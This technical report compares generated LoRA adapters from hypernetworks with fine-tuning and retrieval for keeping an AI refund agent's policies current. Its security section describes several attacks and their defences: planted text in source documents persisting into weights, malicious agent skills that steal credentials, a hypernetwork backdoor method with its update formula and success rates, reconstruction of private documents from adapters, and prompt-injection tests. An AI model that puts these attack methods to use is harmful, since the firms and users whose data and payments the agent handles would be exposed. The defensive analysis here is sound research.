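Agents may tolerate much less boosting. In the ALFWorld experiments from *LatentSkill*, success in familiar settings rose from 43.6% with no adapter to 74.3% at a strength of 0.6. At 1.2, success was 22.9% in familiar settings and 8.2% in new ones. Scaling the generated adapter up by 20% therefore left the agent far worse than using no adapter. LatentSkill adapts seven matrices in every layer and scales all of them, which may explain part of the difference from selective boosting. Small losses also compound over an agent's many steps, so a boost that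 looks safe in question answering needs a separate test on whole tasks.

Cheng and colleagues try to limit the damage with a gate that attaches the adapter only when a question is relevant to the document. The basic version checks whether the two share a word of at least four letters. With the gate, Gemma's TruthfulQA score returned to 31.2%. But the gate matched only 17 of 20 reworded questions until the researchers added common abbreviations and allowed matches on shorter words. Like a keyword search, it could miss a request for "money back", and the agent would then answer without the $200 limit.

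Scaling the adapter also changes how confident the model seems. In the example with invented numbers, multiplying the adapter by 1.5 gives the new limit a probability of 0.62, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.88. The document is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence reflects only the engineer's choice of multiplier. In a well-calibrated model, for example, answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Generating an adapter doesn't seem to improve calibration by itself. *HypeLoRA* found no systematic calibration gain from full generation. A firm that wants the agent to pass uncertain cases to a human would have to recheck the agent's probabilities after every change to the adapter's strength.

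### When the prompt and the adapter disagree

An agent with both retrieval and an adapter can have three different answers to one question. For example, the base model's weights might encode a $500 limit, the adapter might encode $200, and an old draft in the prompt might contain $300.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, created 3,268 conflicts of this kind using SHINE and Qwen3-8B. They chose public facts that Qwen could already recall and had another model write two different false versions of each. They put one version in the prompt and gave the other to the hypernetwork, which turned it into an adapter. Qwen's answers followed the prompt in 57.1% of cases, the adapter in 27.2% and its original knowledge in 8.75%. The remaining answers matched none of the three. Qwen kept its original answer mostly when its confidence in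 that answer had been very high, which fits the override gap.

Zheng and colleagues swapped the two false statements between the prompt and the adapter and reran every case, to check whether Qwen had followed the prompt only because its statements were more believable. Qwen followed the prompt about as often as before, in 1,786 cases instead of 1,866. Of the cases where it had first followed the prompt, it did so again in 70.7%, and so changed its answer. In 21.9% it stuck with the same statement, which was now in the adapter.

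Content still had some influence. Where Qwen had first followed the adapter, it followed the adapter again in 46.3% of cases and stuck with the same statement in 40.3%. If only the location mattered, the first run would not have helped predict the second.

A firm could use this preference to correct an outdated adapter by adding the current rule to the prompt. This would probably work more often than not, but an agent that still follows the adapter in 27% of conflicts is a serious risk when money is involved. The same preference may also lead the agent to follow an old policy returned by the search when the adapter is current. Both conclusions assume that results about public facts also apply to company rules, which these experiments did not test. An instruction about which source to trust might also change the percentages considerably, as it did for Cheng and colleagues.

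Zheng and colleagues found a more direct way to control whether Qwen follows the prompt or the adapter. They recorded how each source changed the model's internal activations just before it answered, and averaged these changes over 1,000 cases. In 100 new cases, adding the average change for one source to the activations made Qwen more likely to follow that source. This could eventually let a firm rank its sources, but the experiment only covers short factual answers from one model.

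### Combining facts from different places

A refund decision often depends on several facts. If the adapter contains the rule that gift cards always need approval, and the order in the prompt shows that the shopper bought one, the agent has to connect the two.

Zheng and colleagues tested such connections with pairs of facts. For example, if Mira works for Halden and Halden is based in Oslo, the answer to "Where is Mira's employer based?" is Oslo. They put the two facts in different places, using real facts for the base model and invented ones for the prompt and the adapter.

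A model could answer this correctly by naming the only city it has been given. The researchers therefore added a second chain, in which Jonas works for Corvin and Corvin is based in Bergen, so the model has to work out which city belongs to which person. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, and the last column averages the results for the two chains.

| Where the first fact is | Where the second fact is | One chain | Two chains |
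|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Prompt | Base model | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3 | 14.7 |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Qwen could usually combine its own knowledge with facts in the prompt, but it almost always failed when one of the facts was in the adapter. The 96.4% score was misleading, since it fell sharply once there were two possible answers.

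When the first fact was in the adapter and the second was in the base model, Qwen usually stopped at the intermediate answer, such as the employer. When there were two chains, it named the employer from the right chain and the one from the wrong chain about equally often. These errors suggest that the adapter stored that the answer was an employer, and which employers were possible, without firmly tying each one to the right person. If the same thing happens with a price list, an agent asked about a coffee machine could give the price of a grinder. That is only an inference, and SHINE adapters did much better on ordinary reading passages, which also contain many facts.

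Cheng and colleagues tested Doc-to-LoRA on questions that required combining a first fact in the adapter with a second in the base model. For example, one document placed an invented company in Portland, Oregon, and the question required knowing the capital of Oregon. Gemma answered 68% of such questions correctly, and Mistral-7B and Qwen-4B each answered 78%. Zheng and colleagues got 0.3% with SHINE when the facts were split the same way.

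How the model was allowed to answer may matter as much as the difference between the hypernetworks. Zheng and colleagues told the model to reply with only the answer. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 64 tokens and accepted any reply that contained the answer, so the model could write down the intermediate fact first. Their test also had only 50 of these questions and no second chain to catch lucky guesses. An agent that writes out its reasoning before acting might therefore do better than SHINE's scores suggest, but a firm would have to test this on its own rules.

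When each of three facts was in a different source, Qwen's score for a single chain ranged from 22% to 68%, depending on which source held which fact. With two chains, it chose the right final answer about as often as the wrong one.

### From stored facts to followed rules

The firm wants its agent to stop before paying $350, not just to state the limit when asked. Most tests of document adapters measure whether an agent can state what a document says, and there is some evidence that acting on it is harder.

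Charakorn and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though for another purpose. They put the SQuAD passage in the prompt and gave the hypernetwork the question and an instruction to output only the answer. When the passage was in the adapter and the question was in the prompt, 72.0% of the model's words had matched the correct answer. Swapping the two reduced this to 4.4%. The replies still contained 58.7% of the correct words, so the adapter had conveyed much of the question, but the model mostly did not follow the instruction to be brief.

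This was a harsh test because the hypernetwork had learned to store documents, not instructions. But the refund policy is also a document that contains instructions. Given this result, an agent with a Doc-to-LoRA adapter might correctly report a limit of $200 and still pay the $350. The agent experiments are consistent with this. Wen and colleagues found that Doc-to-LoRA's original hypernetwork gave their agent a success rate near zero. It became useful only after they trained it on successful runs to generate adapters that produce the right actions.

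In a rule such as "Refunds of up to $200 need no approval", the number itself may also be hard to learn. *Internalizer* (2026), a hypernetwork method aimed at very large models, notes that names and numbers are often the hardest tokens to get into an adapter and often the ones a task depends on. Common words are easier and far more numerous, so ordinary training focuses mostly on them. A model could therefore predict every other word in the refund rule well and still get the limit wrong. To address this, *Internalizer* gives extra weight in the loss to tokens that the adapted model still gets wrong.

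A firm should therefore test how the agent handles requests for $199, $201 and $350, as well as ask it what the limit is, because the two tests could give very different results.

### Several adapters at once

The refunds firm might want one adapter for its policy, another for North's prices and a third for a search procedure. The simplest way to combine them is to add their corrections, but adapters from the same hypernetwork tend to resemble each other. In *LatentSkill*, the adapters for skills in the same field had an average cosine similarity of 0.982. Adding two adapters this similar and of equal size has much the same effect as doubling one of them, unless an engineer scales the sum down. LatentSkill's agent broke down at a strength of only 1.2.

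LatentSkill reduced this problem by splitting the skill documents into parts, generating an adapter for each part and including the shared advice only once. The test used 31 ALFWorld tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, and combined the skill for that task with one for picking things up. The agent completed 21 tasks with the lamp skill alone, 20 with the two full adapters added together and 25 with the separate parts. This is encouraging, but a gain of four tasks over the lamp skill alone could easily be luck.

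*Latent Merger* (2026) merges the hypernetwork's intermediate values for each document, then converts the result into a single adapter. For both Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, this worked better than the standard ways of merging finished adapters. The tests covered only question answering and did not include documents that contradict each other. The combined adapter has a fixed rank, so it may run out of capacity as the number of documents grows.

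Doc-to-LoRA's method of joining chunks avoids that limit by letting the rank grow, but the adapter gets larger with every document. None of these methods gives the model a reliable way to tell which of two policies is newer. If the firm merges an adapter for the $500 policy with one for the $200 policy, it has no good reason to expect the agent to follow the newer one. It is safer to generate a single adapter from the current text alone.

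### Does a frozen base model prevent forgetting?

Generated adapters, like trained LoRA adapters, can cause forgetting even when the base model is frozen, but the forgetting is reversible. Doc-to-LoRA's SQuAD score fell by half, and LatentSkill's agent broke down. In both cases, removing the adapter would restore the original model.

Generated adapters still have an advantage over repeated fine-tuning. When a firm fine-tunes the same weights for every new policy, damage from one run can carry over into the next. A hypernetwork generates each adapter for the original base model, so every update starts from the same weights. If an update goes wrong, the firm can return to the previous adapter immediately.

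Because the hypernetwork starts afresh each time, a new adapter also contains only what the firm gives it for that run. If the firm generates an adapter from the full refund policy and later replaces it with one generated from a short notice about the $200 limit, the agent loses the gift-card rule, which the notice didn't include. In vSFT, the software keeps only the most recent feedback, so an older lesson drops out of the next adapter even if the agent still needs it. The firm therefore has to keep a complete, current text of its rules and generate each new adapter from all of it.

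## What new security risks come with generated weights?

An attacker who can edit the text that a hypernetwork turns into an adapter may be able to change the agent's weights. The hypernetwork generates the adapter without a training run, so a forged sentence in the refund policy could affect payments seconds after somebody saves the file. This table traces an adapter from its source text to the shopper and lists who could interfere along the way.

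| Stage | Who can change it | Who can learn from it | What one mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | Policy editors, and any outsider whose text the firm includes | Anyone with access to the file | Put a false rule into an adapter |
| Hypernetwork | Its developer, contributors to its training data, anyone who can replace the file | Whoever runs it, since it processes every document | Affect every adapter it generates |
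| Adapter store | Anyone who can upload or replace a file | Anyone who can copy a file and run the base model | Change the agent's behaviour or reveal a document |
| Serving software | Engineers who assign adapters to customers | Any customer who can ask questions | Answer South from North's price list |

Researchers have recovered text from adapters and planted backdoors through a hypernetwork that generated image classifiers. But nobody seems to have published an attack that compromises a language model by planting text in a document for a hypernetwork to convert into weights, or by tampering with the hypernetwork itself. For language models, both risks are inferences from how the systems work.

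### Planted text that outlasts the prompt

Hostile source documents already exist. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 131 confirmed malicious skill documents, 82 of which hid the harmful part behind a harmless cover story. Some searched the user's computer for passwords and keys, and others installed malicious software. One was presented as a stock analysis tool but sent all its traffic through a server named in its text. These documents target agents that read skills as text, but a firm could feed the same files to a hypernetwork.

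Suppose the refunds firm generates its adapter from the policy and a page of past cases, and in a complaint on that page a shopper falsely claims that managers have approved refunds of up to $5,000. With retrieval, the false claim would be in the prompt whenever it influenced an answer, so a filter could catch it there and an engineer could find it in the logs afterwards.

Suppose a firm uses a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from text that includes a shopper's complaint, and the complaint contains a malicious sentence. The hypernetwork processes the sentence only once, but if the sentence changes the adapter, it can affect every later request. A filter that scans prompts won't find it, because each prompt contains only the new shopper's message. Deleting the complaint doesn't help until the firm generates a new adapter. *LatentSkill* lists the ability to store and load its adapters without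 keeping the original text as an advantage, but an investigator would need that text to trace the fault.

It's unclear how much of a planted sentence would survive conversion into weights, but these systems try to preserve as much of a document as they can. *SHINE* describes its task as injecting knowledge that may be entirely new to the model or contradict its existing knowledge. *Internalizer* generated adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Given the preceding text, the adapted model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the base model. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a way to encode a prompt's instructions durably in weights without a hypernetwork.

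A false fact would probably carry over into the generated weights better than a planted command, since Doc-to-LoRA's adapters conveyed new facts well and instructions poorly. The override gap wouldn't protect the firm against a forged $5,000 refund limit, because the base model has no refund limit of its own to override. LatentSkill's hypernetwork might convey commands too, because its training rewarded adapters that changed the agent's actions.

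The risk grows when software writes the source text. *Parametric Skills* (2026) builds skills by summarising records of agents' work and includes a pipeline for improving them automatically. vSFT similarly relies on feedback from a supervisor model. If a record includes a web page or a complaint, an outsider's words could reach the weights without any employee reading them. The firm can prevent this by having someone approve the text before the hypernetwork processes it.

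### One hypernetwork behind every adapter

A forged policy affects the adapters made from it, whereas a compromised hypernetwork could affect them all. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, demonstrated this with image classifiers. Their system had 100 clients, each with private pictures. A hypernetwork h on a central server generated a separate classifier for each client:

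θ_i = h(v_i, φ)

Here θ_i is client i's classifier, v_i is a short list of numbers describing the client, and φ is the hypernetwork's weights. An honest client trains its classifier on its own pictures and sends back the change, which the server uses to update φ. The attacker controls a few clients and has already trained a backdoored classifier X. Each of these clients sends

ψ (X − h(v_c, φ))

where v_c describes that client and ψ is a random number between 0 and 1. This update pulls the generated classifier towards X. Because every client's classifier comes from the same φ, the honest clients' classifiers move towards X as well. The random ψ makes it harder for the server to work out what X is.

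On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one malicious client made the backdoor work 43.9% of the time, averaged over the clients, and 20 malicious clients raised the rate to 75.7%. Ordinary poisoning of the clients' training images reached 10.6% with one malicious client and 50.6% with 20. The attack lowered accuracy on normal images by about six percentage points, but the server had no clean version to compare with to spot the drop. A defence that trimmed unusual updates helped against a few malicious clients, but with 15 to 20 of them the backdoor still worked 52% to 71% of the time.

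This attack doesn't transfer directly to Doc-to-LoRA or SHINE, because their developers didn't use updates from outside clients in training. An attacker would have to poison the training data or replace the hypernetwork file that a firm downloads. Poisoning is conceivable because LatentSkill's hypernetwork was trained on skill documents from GitHub, where anyone can publish. Lelle also showed that poisoned data can reliably backdoor an ordinary trained adapter.

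There is also a structural reason to expect a fault to spread. Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared adapters that LatentSkill's hypernetwork had generated for 20 different skills. Their average cosine similarity was 0.88. We can write each adapter as

ΔW(s) = S + D(s)

where S is the average of all the adapters and D(s) is the remainder for document s. The remainders accounted for only 11.6% of the adapters' total squared size. If an attacker changed the hypernetwork so that S contained a backdoor, the refund policy, North's prices and South's prices would all produce backdoored adapters. Comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it, and generating a replacement would reproduce it. The firm would have to replace the hypernetwork and regenerate everything it had made.

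### Reading a document back out of its adapter

Some developers hope that adapters can keep documents private. In *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose sending a cloud service an adapter instead of the text. To test this, they assumed an attacker had obtained many documents together with their adapters. They trained a decoder on almost 30,000 such pairs and used it to try to reconstruct 100 other documents from their adapter weights.

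They scored the results by ROUGE-2 recall, the share of the original's two-word sequences that also appear in the reconstruction. It never exceeded 9%, even after more than ten passes through the training data. Many reconstructions were repetitive nonsense, and one of the best still had the wrong names and dates. A decoder based on a Llama model wrote fluently but also missed the key information. (The paper leaves it unclear whether that attack ran the adapter or only used its numbers as input.)

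An attacker who can run a generated adapter doesn't need to reconstruct the source document to learn what it says. A cloud service with the adapter and the base model could ask the model questions about the document. With an eight-billion-weight Llama model, Chen and colleagues' adapters scored 36.1 on average across question-answering tests, compared with 33.8 when the model read the retrieved text. Their conclusion that recovering precise private information is extremely difficult is therefore too reassuring.

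Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues tested a stronger way to recover a skill document's text from its generated adapter. Their "Executing Writer" attaches the adapter to its base model and adds a second small adapter, trained to make the combined model write out the document. They trained it on about 11,000 skill documents and the adapters that LatentSkill's public hypernetwork generated from them, then tested it on 37 other skills.

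They scored each recovered document against a fixed list of m instructions from the original:

coverage = (number fully stated + ½ × number partly stated) / m

If the refund policy has ten instructions and the recovered text states three fully and two partly, its coverage is 40%, because partly stated instructions count as half. A judge model rated how fully the text stated each instruction. The table gives coverage in per cent, and the last column shows the results when the researchers supplied another skill's adapter.

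| Method | Runs the adapter | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the closest training document | No | 26.9 | |
| Write from a learned summary of the weights | No | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Write from keywords and similar instructions | No | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7 | 1.5 |
| Executing Writer, adapter plus keywords and similar instructions | Yes | 43.7 | 1.3 |

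The learned summary scored the same with the wrong adapter, so its 22.7% came from guessing what skill documents usually contain. The Executing Writer's score fell sharply with the wrong adapter, which is good evidence that its text came from the weights. Even so, 39% of its statements had no support in the original. A second judge model put the Executing Writer's coverage about 20 points higher than the first did, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

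The researchers also measured how much the right adapter helped each method predict the original document s:

G = (1/|s|) E[log q(s | Δ(s)) − log q(s | Δ(s′))]

Here q is the probability that the method assigns to the document, |s| is the document's length in tokens, Δ(s) is the document's own adapter and Δ(s′) is another skill's adapter. The Executing Writer gained about 5,200 bits on a 1,000-token document. The learned summary gained about one bit, while identifying which of the 11,000 training skills an adapter contains takes 13.4 bits. The 5,200-bit figure is inflated because a wrong adapter steers the writer towards the wrong document. Compared with using no adapter, the Executing Writer gained about 2,000 bits, still more than ten times the gain of any method that only read the weights.

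The scores in these two papers aren't comparable. ROUGE-2 counts exact word pairs. If the original is "Refunds above $200 need approval", the reconstruction "Get sign-off for anything over $200" scores zero, although it reveals the whole rule. "Refunds above $900 need approval" scores 50%, even though the limit is wrong. The adapters also differed. Those in the 2025 paper had rank 2 and learned to answer questions about encyclopedia articles. LatentSkill's had rank 8, and its hypernetwork first learned to generate adapters that reproduce a document. But the table compares methods under one measure, and in that comparison running the adapter recovered considerably more than reading its weights.

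### Adapters trained on behaviour alone

The Executing Writer did even better on adapters that Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues had trained to recite documents word for word. For 41 skills from a public benchmark, it recovered 90% to 93% of the prose instructions from rank-64 adapters. The researchers then trained adapters for the same skills by context distillation, using about 240 requests per skill, so the document itself was never a training target. The Executing Writer recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions from these adapters.

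These adapters had learned the document's effects but were never trained to reproduce its words. The Executing Writer had also been trained only on adapters that store their text, so it had not been trained to infer instructions from behaviour. A different version, trained on 45 behavioural adapters, recovered about 7%.

Despite the low figure, the behavioural adapters still carried information about the skill. Without any document, they gave the model 47% to 58% of the benefit of having the skill in its prompt. An attacker can study the adapted model's behaviour instead. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues gave a Claude agent a tool for running the base and adapted models on the same household tasks. In one experiment, the adapters had learned a pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent identified the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never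 named the wrong one. Agents that saw expert demonstrations or only the base model didn't find it.

Private business rules are often arbitrary in the same way. Behavioural training may hide a policy's wording but still expose its numbers. Nobody could guess a $200 limit from general knowledge, but a shopper who sees the agent pay $199 and escalate $201 can work it out.

Nobody has published the same recovery test on Doc-to-LoRA adapters. Their hypernetwork learns from answers about a document, so the original wording may be harder to extract than from a SHINE or LatentSkill adapter. But those answers cover the document's facts, so someone with the adapter could probably get the facts by asking for them.

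An adapter can reveal the general subject of its training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on datasets from five fields, including medicine and code. A classifier identified the field 64% of the time from answers to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was 61% using activations and 42% using weight statistics, but the latter result was too uncertain to establish that weight statistics help. The study was small and used ordinary trained adapters, so it only suggests that generated adapters carry the same risk.

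### When North's adapter answers South

An adapter made from North's price list needs the same access rules as the list, because anyone who can load it into the right base model can ask for North's prices. Engineers may mistake the adapter for a harmless model file, since a person who opens it sees only numbers.

Serving the wrong adapter therefore exposes data. A server may process requests from several customers in one batch, with a separate adapter for each. If two entries in its adapter list get swapped, a buyer at South asks an ordinary question and receives North's price. The prompt contains nothing confidential, so a prompt filter finds nothing, and the log looks normal unless it records which adapter the server used. Each stored adapter needs an owner and the same identity check as a document search.

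Adapters also make it harder to restrict parts of a document to certain users. Suppose North's list includes supplier costs that only managers may see. A retrieval system can leave the costs out of a cashier's prompt, but an adapter made from the whole list can't reliably hide them, so the firm needs another adapter made from the list without the costs. Ten independently restricted sections could require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. If the firm merges North's and South's adapters to save memory, the result may not be safe for either retailer to use.

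If North leaves and asks the firm to erase its prices, the firm must also delete every adapter generated from them, including any still loaded on a server.

### What generated adapters can make safer

Generated adapters have security advantages over a single set of weights trained on both retailers' data. The firm can give each retailer its own adapter, refuse to load North's for anyone else, and remove a faulty one immediately. Wen and colleagues point out that the firm can also store and edit the text and generate the adapter only when needed. It could create North's adapter when a session starts and delete it afterwards, which would leave fewer files to steal, though the text would still need protection.

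Moving rules out of the prompt may also help against prompt injection. LatentSkill tested agents on prompts containing text meant to hijack them. With the skill document in the prompt, success on household tasks fell from 52.9% to 8.6%. With the skill in an adapter, it fell from 74.3% to 38.6%. Agents with the adapter kept about half of their original success rate, which is better but still poor. The test attacked only the prompt and did not measure the effect of hostile text in the skill document.

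A hypernetwork can also generate adapters from safety policies. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) built one for companies whose users need different policies depending on, for example, their age or country. A frozen model turns each policy, such as one on privacy or violence, into an embedding. Attention layers combine the embeddings of only the active policies, and a small network turns the result into an adapter. All layers of the base model share the same adapter weights.

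The training data consisted of the base model's reasoning and answers with different policies in its prompt. The hypernetwork learned to generate adapters that reproduce those responses without the policy text. Further training taught it to prefer responses that matched the active policies over ones that didn't.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested it on two reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. A separate safety model judged the share of responses to harmful requests that were safe:

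| Method | Safe responses, 1.5B model (%) | Safe responses, 7B model (%) | Average tokens per request, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8 | 80.0 | |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 | 2,082 |
| Fine-tuning for one set of policies | 84.5 | 97.0 | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1 | 97.6 | 577 |

Compliance2LoRA improved greatly on the base models and used far fewer tokens than putting the policies in the prompt. Its lead over fine-tuning on the 7B model is too small to mean much. But fine-tuning a separate model for every subset of n policies would take 2ⁿ models, while Compliance2LoRA uses one base model and one hypernetwork.

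The test requests came from the same collection as the training data. The researchers also tested new combinations of policies, but the hypernetwork had already trained on every policy in them. When they switched off misinformation and privacy together, the 7B model reasoned about misinformation 77% less often and privacy 52% less often, with little change for sexual content. This is good evidence that the switches work, but it doesn't show that a firm could add a new refund rule and expect the agent to follow it.

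The switches that turn policies on and off are also a security risk. Turning a policy off made answers in that category less safe, especially where the base model had weak safeguards. An attacker who could change the list of active policies could therefore make answers less safe without tricking the model. The firm should set that list in protected server code and never let the model or a user's message determine it.

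### Auditing an adapter by recovering its document

The methods that expose a document can also help a firm inspect an adapter from an outside supplier. If the supplier describes the adapter as a refund procedure but the Executing Writer produces instructions to collect customers' passwords, the firm has good reason to reject it.

A clean result is weak evidence that an adapter is safe. If the method finds any one instruction 44% of the time, it will miss a planted instruction 56% of the time. Many statements in the recovered text are invented, so it can also make a harmless adapter look harmful. An auditor should test any suspicious sentence by running the agent.

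A check that takes less compute can catch a mislabelled adapter. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues extracted keywords from the weights and measured how well they matched the adapter's supposed document. Across 537 adapters, this score separated the right document from the most similar wrong one with an AUC of 0.905. The check could help the firm notice that a file labelled "refund policy" contains a price list, but it identifies the skill as a whole, so it could miss one altered rule.

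Comparing the base and adapted models is more promising for adapters trained on behaviour. The agent found hidden habits this way, but the adapters showed those habits in about 85% of games. A backdoor that appears only after a rare phrase might never show up in the comparison. Internal activations may also help. After subtracting what three related adapters had in common, the researchers found that the word for each hidden habit ranked first in one of the model's layers. They chose the layer after seeing the results, so the method would be harder to use for an auditor who didn't know the habit.

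Testing each adapter alone can miss problems that appear only in combination. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters for image generators that seemed harmless separately but redirected the images when loaded together. Nobody seems to have shown this with generated adapters for language models, but a firm that combines adapters should test the combinations it plans to use.

If the firm generated an adapter itself, the original text is better evidence than any reconstruction. An employee can check the text, generate the adapter again and compare the two files, which should match apart from small rounding differences. The comparison would expose a file swapped in the store, but not a compromised hypernetwork, which would produce the same bad adapter both times.

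## Which method suits which change, and can they be combined?

The refunds firm can and probably should combine the methods, because the things it wants to change differ in how long they last and how much harm one mistake does. Retrieval suits a price that changes every week, and fine-tuning a way of working that stays the same for a year. North's price list belongs in a store that checks permissions, and the payment code should enforce the $200 limit. It is less clear when to use generated adapters. They may suit long instructions that rarely change and apply to every request, provided the firm runs an open model and finds that the agent follows the adapter as well as it follows the written instructions.

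The table also includes the simplest alternative, which is to put the whole document in every prompt.

| | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Whole document in the prompt | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to update | Hours or days, with tests | Seconds or minutes | Immediate | About a second, plus tests, if a hypernetwork exists for the model |
| Extra cost per request | Little or none | A search and the retrieved tokens | Every token of the document | Little or none |
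| Tracing an answer to its source | Very difficult | Possible from a log of the passages | Possible, but the log doesn't point to a passage | Possible to the document, not to a sentence |
| Removing information | New training run without it | Deletion from the store, caches and memories | Deletion from the prompt | Deletion of the adapter, then a new one from edited text |
| Main reliability failure | Forgetting and outdated facts | Missing or outdated passages | Overlooked details | Facts and rules that the adapter conveys weakly |
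| Main security failure | Lost refusals and poisoned training data | Data exposure and planted text | Exposure of anything in the prompt | Forged text that persists in weights, or another customer's adapter |

A log of retrieved passages shows only what was in the prompt. The model may still have answered from its weights, so an investigator should rerun the request without the passage and see whether the answer changes.

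### Four kinds of change

Suppose North changes its prices every Monday. With retrieval, an employee edits the list 52 times a year. Fine-tuning would take 52 training runs, each followed by tests for forgetting. The tests may be harder than the training, since *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, puts the fine-tuning of a small model at only a few GPU-hours. A hypernetwork could generate all 52 adapters in under a minute, but the firm would have to test those too. The agent doesn't need a similarity search to find a price, because it can send a product code to a database and get back one price or an error.

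Training is better suited to teaching a format that won't change. Ordinary code reads the agent's payment requests, so they must always have the same structure. The Nvidia researchers argue that a small model trained on one format is better than a general model that occasionally writes another. They also suggest saving an agent's own calls as training data. The refunds firm's saved calls would include many payments of $300 or $400 from before the limit changed, so training on them could teach the agent the old limit along with the format.

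A private record, such as a shopper's order history, matters only while the agent is dealing with that shopper. The agent can fetch it through a tool that checks who is asking. Training it into weights would take more work and make it harder to delete.

The $200 limit is a rule that must always hold, and none of the methods in the table can guarantee that.

### Why the refund limit belongs in code

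Fine-tuning, retrieval and adapters all change how likely the agent is to follow a rule. Suppose the agent must not pay out more than $200. If it receives 100,000 requests a day, 5% of them ask for more than that, and it handles 99.9% of those correctly, it would still make five forbidden payments a day.

The payment code can instead apply this test to every payment:

amount + earlier refunds on the order ≤ limit, or a manager's approval is on record

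If the code ignored earlier refunds, the agent could pay $350 as two refunds of $175. The code has to take the limit, the refund history and the approval from the firm's own records, because a shopper might persuade the model to supply false values. It should also process refunds on the same order one at a time. Otherwise two requests could arrive together and both pass the check before the database records either payment.

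This check gives the same result however a shopper words the complaint, and an engineer can test it with a handful of amounts. But if somebody types $2,000 into the database instead of $200, the check applies the wrong limit to every payment.

The agent's prompt should also include the limit. Otherwise, the agent may promise a shopper $350 before the payment fails. The code can return the reason for the refusal so that the agent passes the case to a human instead of trying again.

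Code can enforce only rules that it can check using trustworthy records. For example, a model or a person still has to decide whether a photograph shows a broken coffee machine.

### Comparisons on the same questions

The best-known early comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), favoured retrieval. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that happened after their models' training data ended. They fine-tuned three models, each with about seven billion weights, on Wikipedia articles about the events, and let other copies search the same articles.

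Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, made a similar comparison with more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024, designed to require several facts at once. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. These are the percentages of correct answers for Mistral-7B, which both groups tested:

| Method | Events of 2023 | Events of 2024 |
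|---|---|---|
| No new information | 48.1 | 27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 50.4 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the articles | 58.8 | |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 65.4 |
| Retrieval plus fine-tuning on paraphrases | 83.0 | |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | | 81.3 |

Ovadia and colleagues found that training on the articles helped only a little, even with ten paraphrases of each passage. Adding that training to retrieval lowered the scores of all three models they tested on recent events. On school and university subjects, the combination sometimes but not always beat retrieval alone. These results are now mainly of historical interest because later training methods, such as self-distillation, teach facts much better.

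Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 percentage points on the 2024 events, but the comparison was uneven. The supervised models were trained on questions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from short passages and tested on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same passages, so a training question could reveal the answer to a test question. The supervised models also had a special output layer for choosing among the options, while the models with retrieval got three worked examples in the prompt.

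Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training can mix learning facts with learning the patterns of a test. They didn't train another model on questions about different events, which would have helped separate the two, and they didn't combine supervised training with retrieval. The study is good evidence against training on raw articles, but weak evidence that supervised training beats retrieval.

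Tests of generated adapters usually leave out the step of finding the right document. In their main experiments, Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with distillation, an earlier hypernetwork, the full document in the prompt, and LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens prompts. The adapters did about as well as a prompt cut to 40% of its original length. None of these baselines had to find the document first. Nobody seems to have published a test of fine-tuning, retrieval, long prompts and generated adapters on the same tasks.

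Existing scores allow a rough estimate of how good a search would have to be. On SQuAD, Qwen3-8B scored 22.0 without the passage, 63.6 with an adapter from *SHINE* and 86.8 with the passage in its prompt. Suppose a search finds the passage with probability r, and a failed search leaves the model at 22.0. The expected score with retrieval is then

86.8r + 22.0(1 − r)

This is higher than 63.6 when r is above 0.64, so retrieval would score slightly higher than the adapter if its search succeeded two times out of three. The estimate may overstate retrieval's score, because a wrong passage can mislead the model and push its score below 22.0. It may also overstate the adapter's score, because the 63.6 assumes that the software has already attached the right adapter. If the software has to search for the adapter too, and both searches succeed equally often, retrieval scores higher at any success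 rate.

A short refund policy fits in the prompt, so the agent doesn't need to search for it. The main reason to use an adapter would then be to save money.

### The cost of reading the policy

Suppose the policy is 20,000 tokens long and the agent's software sends the model 100,000 requests a day. Including the whole policy in every prompt adds 2 billion input tokens a day. If a search supplies only 2,000 tokens per request, that falls to 200 million. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the full policy costs $2,000 a day and the search results cost $200.

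If a refund takes five calls to the model, both figures are five times as high, because the agent resends the policy each time.

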